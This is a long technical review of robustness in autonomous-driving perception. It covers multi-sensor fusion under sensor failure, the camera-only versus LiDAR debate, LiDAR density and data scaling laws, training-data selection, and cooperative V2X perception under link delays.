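Sensor layouts also differ in what they cover. The cameras in nuScenes cover the full circle, but *TransFusion* reports that those in the Waymo dataset cover only about 250°. A detector that relies on rear images would be missing about 110° of the view on that vehicle. A LiDAR with fewer beams covers the same directions with fewer points. When Park and colleagues reduced the 32 beams in nuScenes to four, BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 46.4 and CMT's from 70.3 to 54.9.

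### Training a network to do without a sensor

The simplest remedy is random sensor dropout, which deletes one sensor's data from some of the training examples so that the network learns to find objects from the remaining data. CMT is trained this way, which probably explains much of its lead over BEVFusion when LiDAR is missing, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

Hao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained the same network, HIMap, with and without dropout. Their full system, RoboMap, also adds a new fusion module and other training changes. They tested it on 13 corruption combinations: two that affect only the cameras, two that affect only the LiDAR, and nine that affect both. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy on clean data that each version of HIMap keeps.

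| Condition | HIMap | HIMap with dropout | Full RoboMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras crashed | 63.4 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| Camera frames lost | 58.6 | 85.2 | 92.6 |
| Cameras crashed, interference in the LiDAR | 54.2 | 76.6 | 83.3 |
| Cameras and LiDAR misaligned in space | 77.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Cameras and LiDAR out of step in time | 74.9 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| Snow | 23.8 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
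| Mean of all 13 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 82.0 |

Dropout raised HIMap's score on clean data by 0.4 points, and the full system raised it by 2.7. When the cameras crash, HIMap trained with dropout scores about 65 mAP, level with the version trained on LiDAR alone. But when both sensors deliver data that are spatially misaligned, HIMap's accuracy suffers more after dropout training, and a second mapping network, MapTR, fell from 69.1% to 57.1% on the same test. Training with missing data evidently does not prepare a network for contradictory data, and may even make it handle such data worse.

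MoME instead keeps camera and LiDAR features separate for longer. It starts with a fixed set of queries, each a candidate 3D position that the network either refines into a box or discards. Three decoders, called experts, can refine queries. One uses only camera features, one only LiDAR features, and one both. A small router network assigns each query to one expert based on the camera and LiDAR features in a small window around the query's position. If the LiDAR is blocked only on the left, queries there can go to the camera expert while the rest use both sensors.

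Park and colleagues train the three experts on complete data and then freeze them. To train the router, they delete the camera data from a third of the examples and the LiDAR data from another third, and teach it to pick the right expert in each case. The trained router sends 92% of queries to the camera expert when the LiDAR is missing. When the LiDAR covers only the front 120°, a condition not included in its training, the router sends 62% of queries to the camera expert, close to the two thirds of the circle that the LiDAR no longer covers.

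When Park and colleagues ran all three experts and kept the most confident answer, the score on clean data fell to 33.4 mAP because the experts' confidence values are not on a common scale. Running all three also adds 40 ms per frame to CMT's 270 ms, whereas the router adds 4 ms. When the router used features from the whole scene, the system kept 74% of its accuracy, compared with 78% for CMT. Using a local window instead raised the system's share to just over 80%. MoME also scores 0.9 points more than CMT on clean data, so its tolerance of missing sensors does not reduce measured accuracy there.

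### A sensor that is present but wrong

Software can often detect a missing sensor because no data arrive. But a faulty sensor may keep sending images or points in the right format, and a router trained only on complete sensor failures is unlikely to have learned to avoid that data. MoME sends 99% of its queries in fog and 95% in snow to the expert that uses both sensors. The router therefore barely changes its routing in bad weather, though this may well be the right choice, since MoME does well on both tests.

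Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, found a much worse case. MoME scored 10.8 mAP under simulated crosstalk (stray pulses from another LiDAR). The same copy of MoME scored 42.4 with no LiDAR at all, so switching the faulty sensor off would have roughly quadrupled its accuracy. This seems to be a weakness of MoME rather than of fusion in general. Published results put BEVFusion at 67.3 under crosstalk, although that is an average over five severity levels and Thai and colleagues used only level 2.

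One way to deal with faulty data is to estimate how reliable each part of the input is and give the unreliable parts less weight. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, built this into an end-to-end model called VG-SAF. During training, a program damages the input and records how badly it has damaged each point, as a value M from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The camera and LiDAR networks learn to output an uncertainty V for each part of their view, with the target

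V_target = V_clean · exp(αM)

For most outputs α is 3, so a destroyed patch should come out about 20 times as uncertain as the same patch when clean. The fusion step then multiplies the features in each cell by

A = t · exp(−ηV)

Here η is a learned positive number, and t is the trust placed in the whole sensor relative to the other. With η = 0.1, the exponential term would be 0.90 for a clean cell with V = 1 and 0.14 for a destroyed one with V = 20. If mud covers one corner of the image, the weighting therefore suppresses that corner and leaves the rest usable. The trust t stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so the model never discards a sensor entirely.

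Tao and colleagues tested the model in closed loop on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. The main baseline was TransFuser, an earlier fusion model with the same backbone networks.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
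| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The gains of 8.5 to 13.7 points are large, but scores vary between runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7. Violations also remain common. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF completes 91% of the route on average, but penalties roughly halve its score. The comparison doesn't include a model that ignores the damaged sensor and drives using only the intact one, so we can't tell whether weighting the sensors works better than switching the damaged one off. VG-SAF was also trained on the same types of fault it was tested on, so its driving scores are little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

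Most of the benefit seems to come from weighting whole sensors by trust rather than from weighting individual cells. Tao and colleagues switched off parts of the trained model with about half of both inputs damaged. The typical error in the planned path was about 1.3 m with no weighting, 0.4 m with sensor-level trust alone, and 0.3 m with both. The 1.3 m probably overstates the error of a model trained without weighting, since this one was trained with it. A flaw of the trust value is that it is relative. As damage to both sensors grew, the model gave the camera more weight even though the camera was failing too, because its LiDAR uncertainty rose faster. The trust value also barely changes when colours shift, and when a signal disappears completely, the uncertainty map can no longer locate anything reliable.

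Thai and colleagues repair the features before fusion. They freeze a trained detector and insert small modules where camera and LiDAR features enter the fusion step. Each module computes a correction and adds it to the features. The corrections start at zero, so the modified detector initially behaves exactly like the original. Training on synthetically corrupted data then adjusts only the new modules. This suits a manufacturer with a detector already in service, because the main network does not need retraining.

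On KITTI-C, the method raised one fusion detector's average score under corruption from 73.7 to 77.0 and its score in snow from 34.6 to 54.7, without reducing clean accuracy. Adding the modules to MoME on nuScenes helped much less. The score with a narrowed LiDAR view rose by 2.3 points, but clean accuracy fell by 0.5 and the score with no LiDAR fell by 0.3. Corrections of this kind can only strengthen evidence that is still in the data. Crosstalk remained a serious problem, with a score of 16.3 mAP. The share of clean accuracy that MoME keeps under sensor failures rose from 80.1% to 81.4%, but about half of that increase comes from the lower clean score in the denominator.

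### Filling gaps with stored images of the route

When a vehicle's view is blocked, it can also use images taken earlier. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) collected Google Street View images at 5 m intervals along the lanes of a test area and encoded them with a vision network. The encodings for 6.5 square kilometres take up 939 MB. While driving, the system uses the vehicle's location and intended turn to retrieve 20 encodings, covering about 100 m of road ahead, and passes them to an end-to-end planner. If snow covers the camera, the stored images can still show a stop sign ahead.

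With clean cameras, the stored images raised one planner's composite driving score from 44.9 to 48.6. Heavy synthetic mud on the cameras reduced the score by 53%, to 21.0, without the stored images and by 32.5%, to 32.8, with them. Across five types of dirt and frost, the stored images reduced the average loss from 20.6% to 13.9%. They helped little against frost, where the loss was 22.9% without them and 21.6% with them.

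Stored images can also mislead the planner, since they may be outdated or come from the wrong place. Yeon and colleagues tested this by retrieving images from 500 m away. A version that could use only the retrieved images lost 19.6% of its score and fell well below the planner without memory. The full version also has learned fallback values that do not depend on location. The share of its attention on these values rose from 29% to 97%, and it lost only 6.8% of its score, staying slightly above the planner without memory. Yeon and colleagues did not test wrong stored images together with muddy cameras, which would leave the planner with the least reliable information.

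Even perfect stored images show only the permanent parts of a street. They can show a sign or lane marking that is now hidden, but not a van that stopped there five minutes ago. A vehicle with a blinded camera still needs another live sensor to detect moving objects.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla and most other robotaxi developers have long disagreed about whether cars need LiDAR or radar in addition to cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called LiDAR "a fool's errand" at an investor event in April 2019. In May 2021 Tesla began delivering cars without radar in North America, and its driving software now relies on about eight exterior cameras. Waymo has also cut sensors, partly to save money, but it has kept all three types. Its sixth-generation system, presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five LiDARs.

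Musk mainly argues that cameras and a good enough network should suffice because people drive by sight on roads built for human eyes. This is persuasive for clear conditions, but people also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down or stop when they cannot see. A network can interpret a poor image better than a person does, and the FogDrive results suggest that training recovers much of the loss, though it cannot help the network detect a pedestrian who has left no trace in the image.

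Tesla also argues that extra sensors can conflict with the cameras. In August 2025 Musk wrote that LiDAR and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", because when they disagree with the cameras, the system has to choose which to use. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had described such a conflict, in which radar picked up a bridge over the road and caused needless braking. The experiments above show that contention is a real problem, since MoME did far worse with a faulty LiDAR than with none. BEVFusion also can't detect anything without its LiDAR, whereas a camera-only network doesn't depend on one.

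However, CMT and MoME keep working on cameras alone, so adding sensors does not have to create that dependence. Disagreement between sensors can also be useful. If an obstacle appears in the radar data but not in the camera images, the vehicle can slow down until the conflict is resolved. A system with only one type of sensor avoids many of these conflicts, but it has fewer ways to detect its own errors. Musk said that conflicts between sensors were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Waymo opened freeway trips to the public that November.

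The case for redundancy rests on the idea that different sensors fail at different times. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, takes this furthest with what it calls True Redundancy, in which one subsystem perceives the scene with cameras alone and another with radar and LiDAR. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 hours, so that p = 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of p², or once in 100 million hours. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of failures hits both:

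P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If just 1% of failures have a shared cause, the combined failure rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in a million hours. That is 100 times higher than if failures were independent, but still 100 times lower than for a single subsystem. Shared causes could include wet snow covering every sensor, a power fault or a software bug. Additional cameras also add some redundancy, especially against a single broken lens, but fog and low sun tend to affect several cameras at once.

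Cameras have less of a cost advantage over LiDAR than they used to. In late 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said it would sell its next LiDAR for passenger cars for under $200. A robotaxi, however, needs several sensors, some of them more capable, and they all need cleaning and calibration. Carmakers have since moved both towards LiDAR and away from it. XPeng left it out of its P7+ saloon in 2024, while Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add one to its R2.

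The detection experiments support having a second type of sensor, provided that the network can work without it and can tell when to ignore it. They do not measure the performance of Tesla's own network, which has learned from far more driving than nuScenes contains, and US regulators are still investigating crashes of Teslas in reduced visibility. The need for a second sensor also depends on who is expected to take over when the cameras cannot cope. In a supervised car, it is the driver. A driverless taxi with only cameras could stay safe by refusing to drive in fog or heavy snow, if it can recognise them in time. Its sensors would be cheaper, but it would lose a few hours of service in Austin and many more in a city with long winters.

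## How much data does a system need, per object and per driving condition?

A vehicle can collect too little data about an object even when all its sensors work. For example, a LiDAR may put only three points on a pedestrian 100 m away, too few to show a shape. Training data can also include too little of a driving condition, such as one hour of snow on a dark country road among thousands of hours of dry daylight. A denser sensor helps with the distant pedestrian, and more recordings of snowy roads at night help with the snow.

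### LiDAR returns on a pedestrian

A scanning LiDAR fires its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between neighbouring pulses widen with distance. If the pulses are Δφ apart horizontally and Δθ apart vertically, in radians, the gaps at range R are RΔφ and RΔθ. An upright object of width w and height h then produces about this many returns:

N ≈ (w / RΔφ) · (h / RΔθ) = wh / (R² Δφ Δθ)

At 50 m, a LiDAR with a spacing of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically leaves gaps of 17 cm and 35 cm between points. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall therefore produces 2.9 × 4.9, or about 14 returns. At 100 m both gaps double and the count falls to a quarter. The 0.4° vertical spacing is about that of the 64-beam LiDAR used for KITTI, whose beams span −23.6° to 3.2° according to *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

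| Range | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, half the beams | Car from behind (1.8 × 1.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 56 | 28 | 177 |
| 50 m | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| 100 m | 3.5 | 1.7 | 11 |

Removing every other LiDAR beam doubles the vertical gap between beams and halves the number of returns from an object, N. Since N falls with the square of the range, a LiDAR that gets 14 returns from the pedestrian at 50 m would get the same 14 at 35 m with half the beams, a loss of about 30% in range.

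These are averages for a flat, upright panel. At 100 m the pedestrian may catch two to six pulses, depending on where the beams fall. Dark clothing, fog or a parked car in front lowers the number further. Many detectors merge successive sweeps to get more points, but this smears anything that moves between sweeps.

### Removing beams from recordings

Accuracy falls much more slowly than the number of points. In Park and colleagues' test, BEVFusion kept about two thirds of its score with four of 32 lidar beams. But BEVFusion also uses cameras, and nuScenes scores cars only out to 50 m and pedestrians out to 40 m. These results provide little evidence about detecting a pedestrian at 100 m, where losing half the beams may leave a single return.

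A detector that loses beams has less information and also receives a sparser point cloud than those it was trained on. Wei and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch by deleting beams from the training data to match the sparser sensor's density. They found that matching the density mattered more than keeping the detail the deleted beams provided. Interpolating extra beams into the sparse cloud produced noisy points that distorted the shapes of objects. ST3D, a general method that retrains a detector on its own predictions for the new sensor, reduced accuracy on KITTI when only the number of beams differed.

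The training data should match the new sensor's beams per degree, not just its beam count, because sensors spread their beams over different angles. Suppose the training LiDAR has 64 beams over 20° and the new one has 32 beams over 40°. The new sensor has a quarter as many beams per degree, so the training data should keep 16 beams, not 32. Wei and colleagues also thinned the points along each beam. To recover some of the lost accuracy, they trained the detector to reproduce the internal features of a second network trained on the full point cloud.

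### Enough points, but in an unfamiliar pattern

A detector can fail on a new LiDAR even when it gets plenty of points. The LiDAR above puts about five rows of three points on a pedestrian at 50 m. A LiDAR with a spacing of 0.08° by 1.0° would also put 14 points there, but in two rows of seven. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians as tall, narrow stacks of points may not recognise two short lines, one at knee height and one at chest height. Mounting position also changes the point cloud. A LiDAR on the corner of a bus has a different view of a car's side from one on a taxi roof, and where the fields of view of several LiDARs overlap, the cloud is denser than any one of them would produce.

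*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) measured this with two vehicles run by TIER IV, a Japanese developer of driving software. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around the body. The bus has 40-beam and short-range 64-beam LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners. Both datasets cover urban and suburban roads in Japan and follow the same labelling rules. The scores are mAP for CenterPoint, the LiDAR detector that Dong and colleagues also tested.

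| Training data | Tested on the taxi | Tested on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi only | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| Bus only | – | 62.0 |
| Both | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Both, then fine-tuned for the tested vehicle | 64.7 | 65.6 |

A detector scores 9 points lower when it is trained on a different vehicle's recordings. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this drop to the sensor layout, but the scores by object class suggest a second cause. On the bus's recordings, the taxi-trained detector scores 36.4 at detecting buses, and the detector trained on both datasets scores 86.6. That one class accounts for about 10 of the 11.4 mAP points between the two detectors. Adding the bus's recordings to the training data also raised bus detection on the taxi's own data from 49.7 to 66.4, where the layout had not changed. The taxi's training data probably contained too few useful examples of buses, which would explain much of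 the drop attributed to the sensors.

Pooling data from different vehicles helped both of them here, but it doesn't always help. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier results in which training CenterPoint jointly on KITTI, ONCE, nuScenes and Waymo lowered its score on all four, with a drop from 40.2 to 6.4 on Waymo. Those datasets differ in country and labelling rules as well as in LiDAR.

Two other groups tried to make networks depend less on the scan pattern. Most detectors receive each point's position relative to the sensor, so the same car door has different coordinates when the sensor moves. *GBlobs* (2025) instead describes the local shape formed by neighbouring points. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, left the input unchanged but trained a network to predict a fuller model of the scene,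 built by merging many scans, from a single scan. In some setups this improved results on LiDARs the network had not seen before, although the task was to label points by class, not to detect objects. Since the input had no more points than before, missing measurements cannot explain all of the original drop in performance.

### Pixels on an object

Camera resolution sets a similar limit, because the number of pixels on an object also falls with the square of its distance. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains its network on camera images shrunk from 3840 pixels wide to 960. If the camera covers 60°, a pedestrian at 100 m is about 62 pixels tall in the original image and 15 in the shrunk one. The shrunk image still has nearly 70 pixels on the pedestrian, compared with the LiDAR's three or four points, but the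 pixels don't measure distance.

Finer detail can also make planning worse. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested an end-to-end model in the CARLA simulator. The model succeeded on 36% of test routes when its planner used all 10,000 cells of a top-down feature map, and on 57% after they removed the outer strips and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger ones. They suspect that the planner had been memorising irrelevant landmarks. With only 240 cells, success fell to 41%.

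### How error falls as training data grow

Researchers estimate the value of more training data by training the same model on ever larger datasets and fitting a curve to its errors. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and it often has this form:

E(D) = E∞ + k · D^(−c)

Here D is the amount of data, E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and k and c are fitted constants. If E∞ is zero, the curve is a pure power law, and every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−c).

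Zheng and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained an end-to-end model on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million driving demonstrations. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell with the amount of data as a pure power law with exponent c = 0.188. Each doubling of the data cut this error by 12%, so halving it takes about 40 times as much data.

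In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), an NVIDIA-led group, found that the gains shrink faster than this. They trained their model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. It predicts the car's path for the next three seconds from a front camera image, the car's own motion and the intended manoeuvre. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of that path from 0.936 m to 0.912 m, a drop of less than 3%. They estimate that cutting the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000.

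The last figure is so large because the fitted curve is nearly flat. Its floor, E∞, is only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so even unlimited data would not improve this model by 10%. Extrapolation is also unreliable, since curves fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. The floor depends on the model as well as the task, because a larger image network matched the small one's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

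Waymo has published the largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It draws on roughly 500,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, given their past movements, the road layout and the traffic lights. They don't process images or point clouds, so the results concern how much driving behaviour a model must observe, not sensor quality. Prediction loss fell as a power law of training computation, again with a constant floor. With ten times as much computation, the best results come from a model about 4.3 times as large and a dataset about 2.8 times as large.

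At equal computation, Waymo's best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models, so they were trained on far more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful. Recordings mostly show cars going straight, so a training set must be large to include enough of anything else.

Closed-loop results vary more. In NVIDIA's simulator, the distance the model drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at about 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model trained by imitation whose results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. In Waymo's simulations, by contrast, failures kept falling as model size and the amount of training increased.

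Holtz and colleagues found that whether progress stalls as training data grows can depend on the type of planner. One of their planners outputs a single best estimate. If some drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, that estimate may lie between the two paths, where the obstacle is. The other is a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible path. The single-estimate planner's progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes, but the diffusion planner was still improving steadily on the largest dataset. A plateau in one planner is therefore weak evidence that more data would not help in general.

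### Do rare conditions benefit as much as common ones?

Naumann and colleagues kept the mix of conditions constant as their dataset grew. About 70% of the driving was on dry roads, 25% on wet roads and 5% on snow or ice, and 9% was at night. The full 8,192 hours therefore include about 410 hours on snow or ice. If the conditions are independent, only 37 of those hours are at night, and about an hour and a half of that night driving is on rural roads.

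If the error in each condition depends only on the hours recorded in that condition, and follows the same power law in all of them, then doubling the whole dataset reduces the error by the same percentage in snow as on dry roads. But the error in snow would stay higher, because snow has a fourteenth as many hours as dry roads. A model trained on 8,192 hours would do as well in snow as one trained on 585 hours does on dry roads. In practice the gap could be smaller, since much of what a model learns on dry roads also applies in snow, or larger, since snow is harder. Errors broken down by weather would settle this for Naumann and colleagues' model, but they did not publish them.

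They did publish errors by manoeuvre. The table shows the results for the smaller image network; the reductions come from the fitted curves.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Final error with 8,192 hours | Reduction since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | about 40% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | about 40% |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.54 m | about 30% |

Turns and lane changes, the two rare manoeuvres, both end up with much larger errors, but only lane changes have clearly gained less from the extra data. Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because turns are nearly as rare. A lane change may be harder to predict from a single image because the driver can start it at almost any moment.

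Some skills appear only once the dataset is large. Holtz and colleagues' model learned to merge into slower traffic to let an emergency vehicle pass only after they added 8,000 simulated scenarios to the dataset. A smooth curve of average performance would not have predicted this.

A model may also cope with a situation that is missing from its training data if it has learned the parts separately. Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of two scenario types from the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training demonstrations, the model made clearly larger errors in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had nearly closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on the similar familiar scenarios. It had presumably combined highway driving with steering around obstacles at low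 speed. This is encouraging for unusual traffic, but it may not extend to a cracked lens, which adds distortions that clean images don't contain.

### Targeted collection against volume

Adding examples of the scenarios a model handles badly takes far less data than adding examples of every scenario. Zheng and colleagues increased the share of training data for two scenario types on which their model did badly, while holding the total at 2 million demonstrations. The error is again the average distance from the human driver's path.

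| Scenario | Examples | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road or highway | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding fewer than 2,000 examples of joining a main road, or 0.1% of the dataset, cut the error in that scenario by a quarter. If the overall power law held for this scenario too, the same improvement from volume alone would take about 4.5 times the data, or 7 million more demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison only in open loop and for only two of their 23 scenario types.

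A developer with a large archive needs to decide which clips to use. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced a method for this called MOSAIC. It sorts the clips into groups, for example by city, and estimates from small training runs how much the driving score would rise after adding n clips from each group:

ΔU(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

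Here a is the most that the group can add, and τ sets how quickly its gains shrink. MOSAIC adds clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest predicted gain. Suppose group A has a = 4 points and τ = 200 clips, and group B has a = 8 and τ = 2,000. The first clip from A adds 0.02 points and the first from B adds 0.004, so MOSAIC starts with A. After about 320 clips, A's gain per clip has dropped to B's level, and MOSAIC starts adding clips from B too. In the experiment, clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, clips from Pittsburgh kept helping for longer, and clips from Las Vegas added the least.

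A model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips scored 80.4 out of 100 for safe, rule-abiding driving after 4,000 randomly chosen clips were added to its training data. It scored 81.7 with only 1,000 added clips when MOSAIC chose them. On a smaller dataset that its creators had already filtered for difficult scenes, MOSAIC matched the performance of training on the whole pool with 42% fewer clips.

The selection may look slightly better than it is, because Dimlioglu and colleagues seem to have used the same validation clips to fit the curves and to score the result. But a simpler method, which picks clips that differ as much as possible from one another without using the driving score, needed only a quarter as many clips as random selection to reach 80.4, so most of the saving seems to come from avoiding repetition.

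Choosing the clips on which the model was least certain scored 73.5 after 4,000 clips, worse than choosing at random. Fleets that upload footage whenever the software is unsure may therefore collect moments that are ambiguous or unusual but not useful for training. Generating more rare events is also not enough, since *OpenLongTail* (2026) found that the benefit of synthetic clips depended on how closely they matched the target situations.

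MOSAIC scores clips by their effect on the model's performance in a chosen set of test scenes. If that set contains no freezing fog, improving performance in freezing fog doesn't raise a clip's score, so the method may not select such clips even if the archive has plenty and the model drives badly in those conditions.

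## What happens when the connection to other vehicles or to remote staff fails?

An automated vehicle may use information it receives by radio. Object detection, planning, steering and braking normally run on board, so they continue when the signal drops. Cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share sensor data or detections, stops without a link, and its data are useful for only a fraction of a second. Remote assistance, in which staff respond to a driverless vehicle's requests without steering it, also needs a link, but a stopped vehicle can wait a few seconds for a response. Map and fleet updates, such as notice of a closed road, can be delayed the longest. A vehicle that misses an update continues with its stored version, which causes problems only if something has changed.

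### What vehicles can share

Suppose a parked lorry hides a pedestrian from an approaching car, but a roadside unit with a LiDAR on a traffic-light pole has a clear view. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to share that view with the car. In early fusion, the roadside unit sends its raw points, and the car runs one detector on the combined point clouds. In intermediate fusion, the roadside unit's network turns its points into a feature map, which the car merges with its own. In late fusion, the roadside unit detects objects itself and sends only their bounding boxes.

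Sharing raw data preserves the most evidence. If two sensors each have three points on a pedestrian, the six points together may be enough for a detection, whereas in late fusion, which shares only detected boxes, both sensors might fail to produce one. But raw data need far more bandwidth. A sweep of 100,000 points at 16 bytes per point takes up 1.6 MB, so ten sweeps a second need 128 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Fifty boxes of 36 bytes each, sent at the same rate, need only about 0.14 Mbit/s.

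Feature maps vary greatly in size. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic with three cars and a roadside unit, all carrying LiDAR and commercial C-V2X radios, which use a cellular standard for messages between vehicles and their surroundings. They measured how long the radios took to deliver each network's features and how accurately the network detected objects with those delays. The accuracy figures are mAP@0.5 for a car that receives data from all three partners.

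| Network | Data per partner and frame | Time to deliver one frame from one car | Accuracy with an unlimited link | Accuracy over the real radios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 10 MB | 64 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 0.50 MB | 2.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.34 MB | 1.3 s | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ERMVP | 0.35 MB | 1.7 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoSDH | 0.06 MB | 0.3 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

CoSDH is the least accurate of these networks with an unlimited link and the most accurate over real radios, because it sends features only for selected regions. Even so, it needs 0.3 seconds for a frame that the next one should replace after 0.1 seconds. V2VNet loses 69% of its accuracy. (Wu and colleagues give the largest loss as 49%, which fits their results only as percentage points under a looser matching rule.)

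Adding partners can make matters worse because they all compete for the same radio channel. V2X-ViT's delivery time rises from 1.3 seconds with one car to 10 seconds with all three partners. V2VNet's score falls from 0.33 with only the roadside unit to 0.23 with all three partners. Cars that shared nothing scored between 0.18 and 0.24, so V2VNet gains roughly nothing from cooperating with all three. Under the looser matching rule, it scores below all the cars that shared nothing.

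But those single-car scores come from two older detectors. On the same recordings, a LiDAR detector built on BEVFusion scored 0.38 with one car's data when Wu and colleagues measured overlap in 3D, and 0.56 when they measured it from above. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### Delay and position error

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m per second. A message that is 0.3 seconds old therefore places it 4.2 m behind its true position, nearly a full car length. For a car of length L that has moved a distance s along its own direction, the overlap score between the old and new boxes is

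IoU = (L − s) / (L + s)

With L = 4.5 m and s = 4.2 m, the score is 0.03. It falls below the usual threshold of 0.5 once s exceeds 1.5 m, which happens after 0.11 seconds. Safety applications have similar limits. The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) lists a maximum delay of 100 ms for warnings about emergency vehicles and slow vehicles.

A receiver can correct much of this error if the message includes a timestamp and the car's speed. It moves the box forward by 4.2 m, leaving only the error from any change in speed. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² during the 0.3-second delay, that error is ½ × 5 × 0.3², or about 0.23 m. With a two-second delay, it would be 10 m. A feature map is harder to correct because it mixes moving and parked objects in one grid.

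Cooperative perception also depends on how accurately each sender estimates its own position and heading. A heading error of 1° shifts the reported position of an object 50 m away by 0.9 m, and the receiver can't detect this error from a timestamp.

Guo and colleagues tested both problems in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, with a roadside unit always near the car. They delayed messages by 500 to 1,000 ms, or shifted the sender's assumed position by up to 0.6 m along each axis and its heading by up to 0.6°. The table gives the driving scores. V2X-ViT, a network from 2022, and the older F-Cooper both share features.

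| System | Normal link | Delayed messages | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Car alone | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

Sharing improves driving in every case with a normal link. But V2X-ViT does worse than driving alone when messages arrive late, and early fusion and F-Cooper do worse when positions are wrong. V2X-ViT has the best score with a good link and the worst with a slow one, so a ranking under ideal conditions is a poor guide to which system to deploy. In one run with delayed messages, the car failed to detect a vehicle crossing a junction in time and hit it, although it had slowed down for the same vehicle with a normal link.

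The test is small. All the collision rates are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests that Guo and colleagues used 19 routes. If so, V2X-ViT collided on five routes with a normal link and eight with delays, while the lone car collided on seven. A difference of one route is weak evidence that delayed sharing is worse than no sharing, but the evidence that delays remove nearly all the benefit is stronger. The delays are also plausible, since V2X-ViT's features took even longer to arrive over the CooperScene radios.

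### Newer designs for poor links

V2X-INCOP (2023) handles interrupted links by replacing missing messages with information from earlier ones. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) sends only the most useful features, and at CooperScene's 1.6 Mbit/s per link it needs 45 ms from the LiDAR measurement to the combined detection. Losing 30% of its feature packets lowered average precision by only 0.6 points on two real-world datasets. With position noise of up to 1 m and 1°, it scored 65.7, against 61.4 for CoAlign, an earlier method. However, the packet losses were random, so each object's other packets often still arrived, whereas a lorry that blocks the antenna for two seconds could remove all of them.

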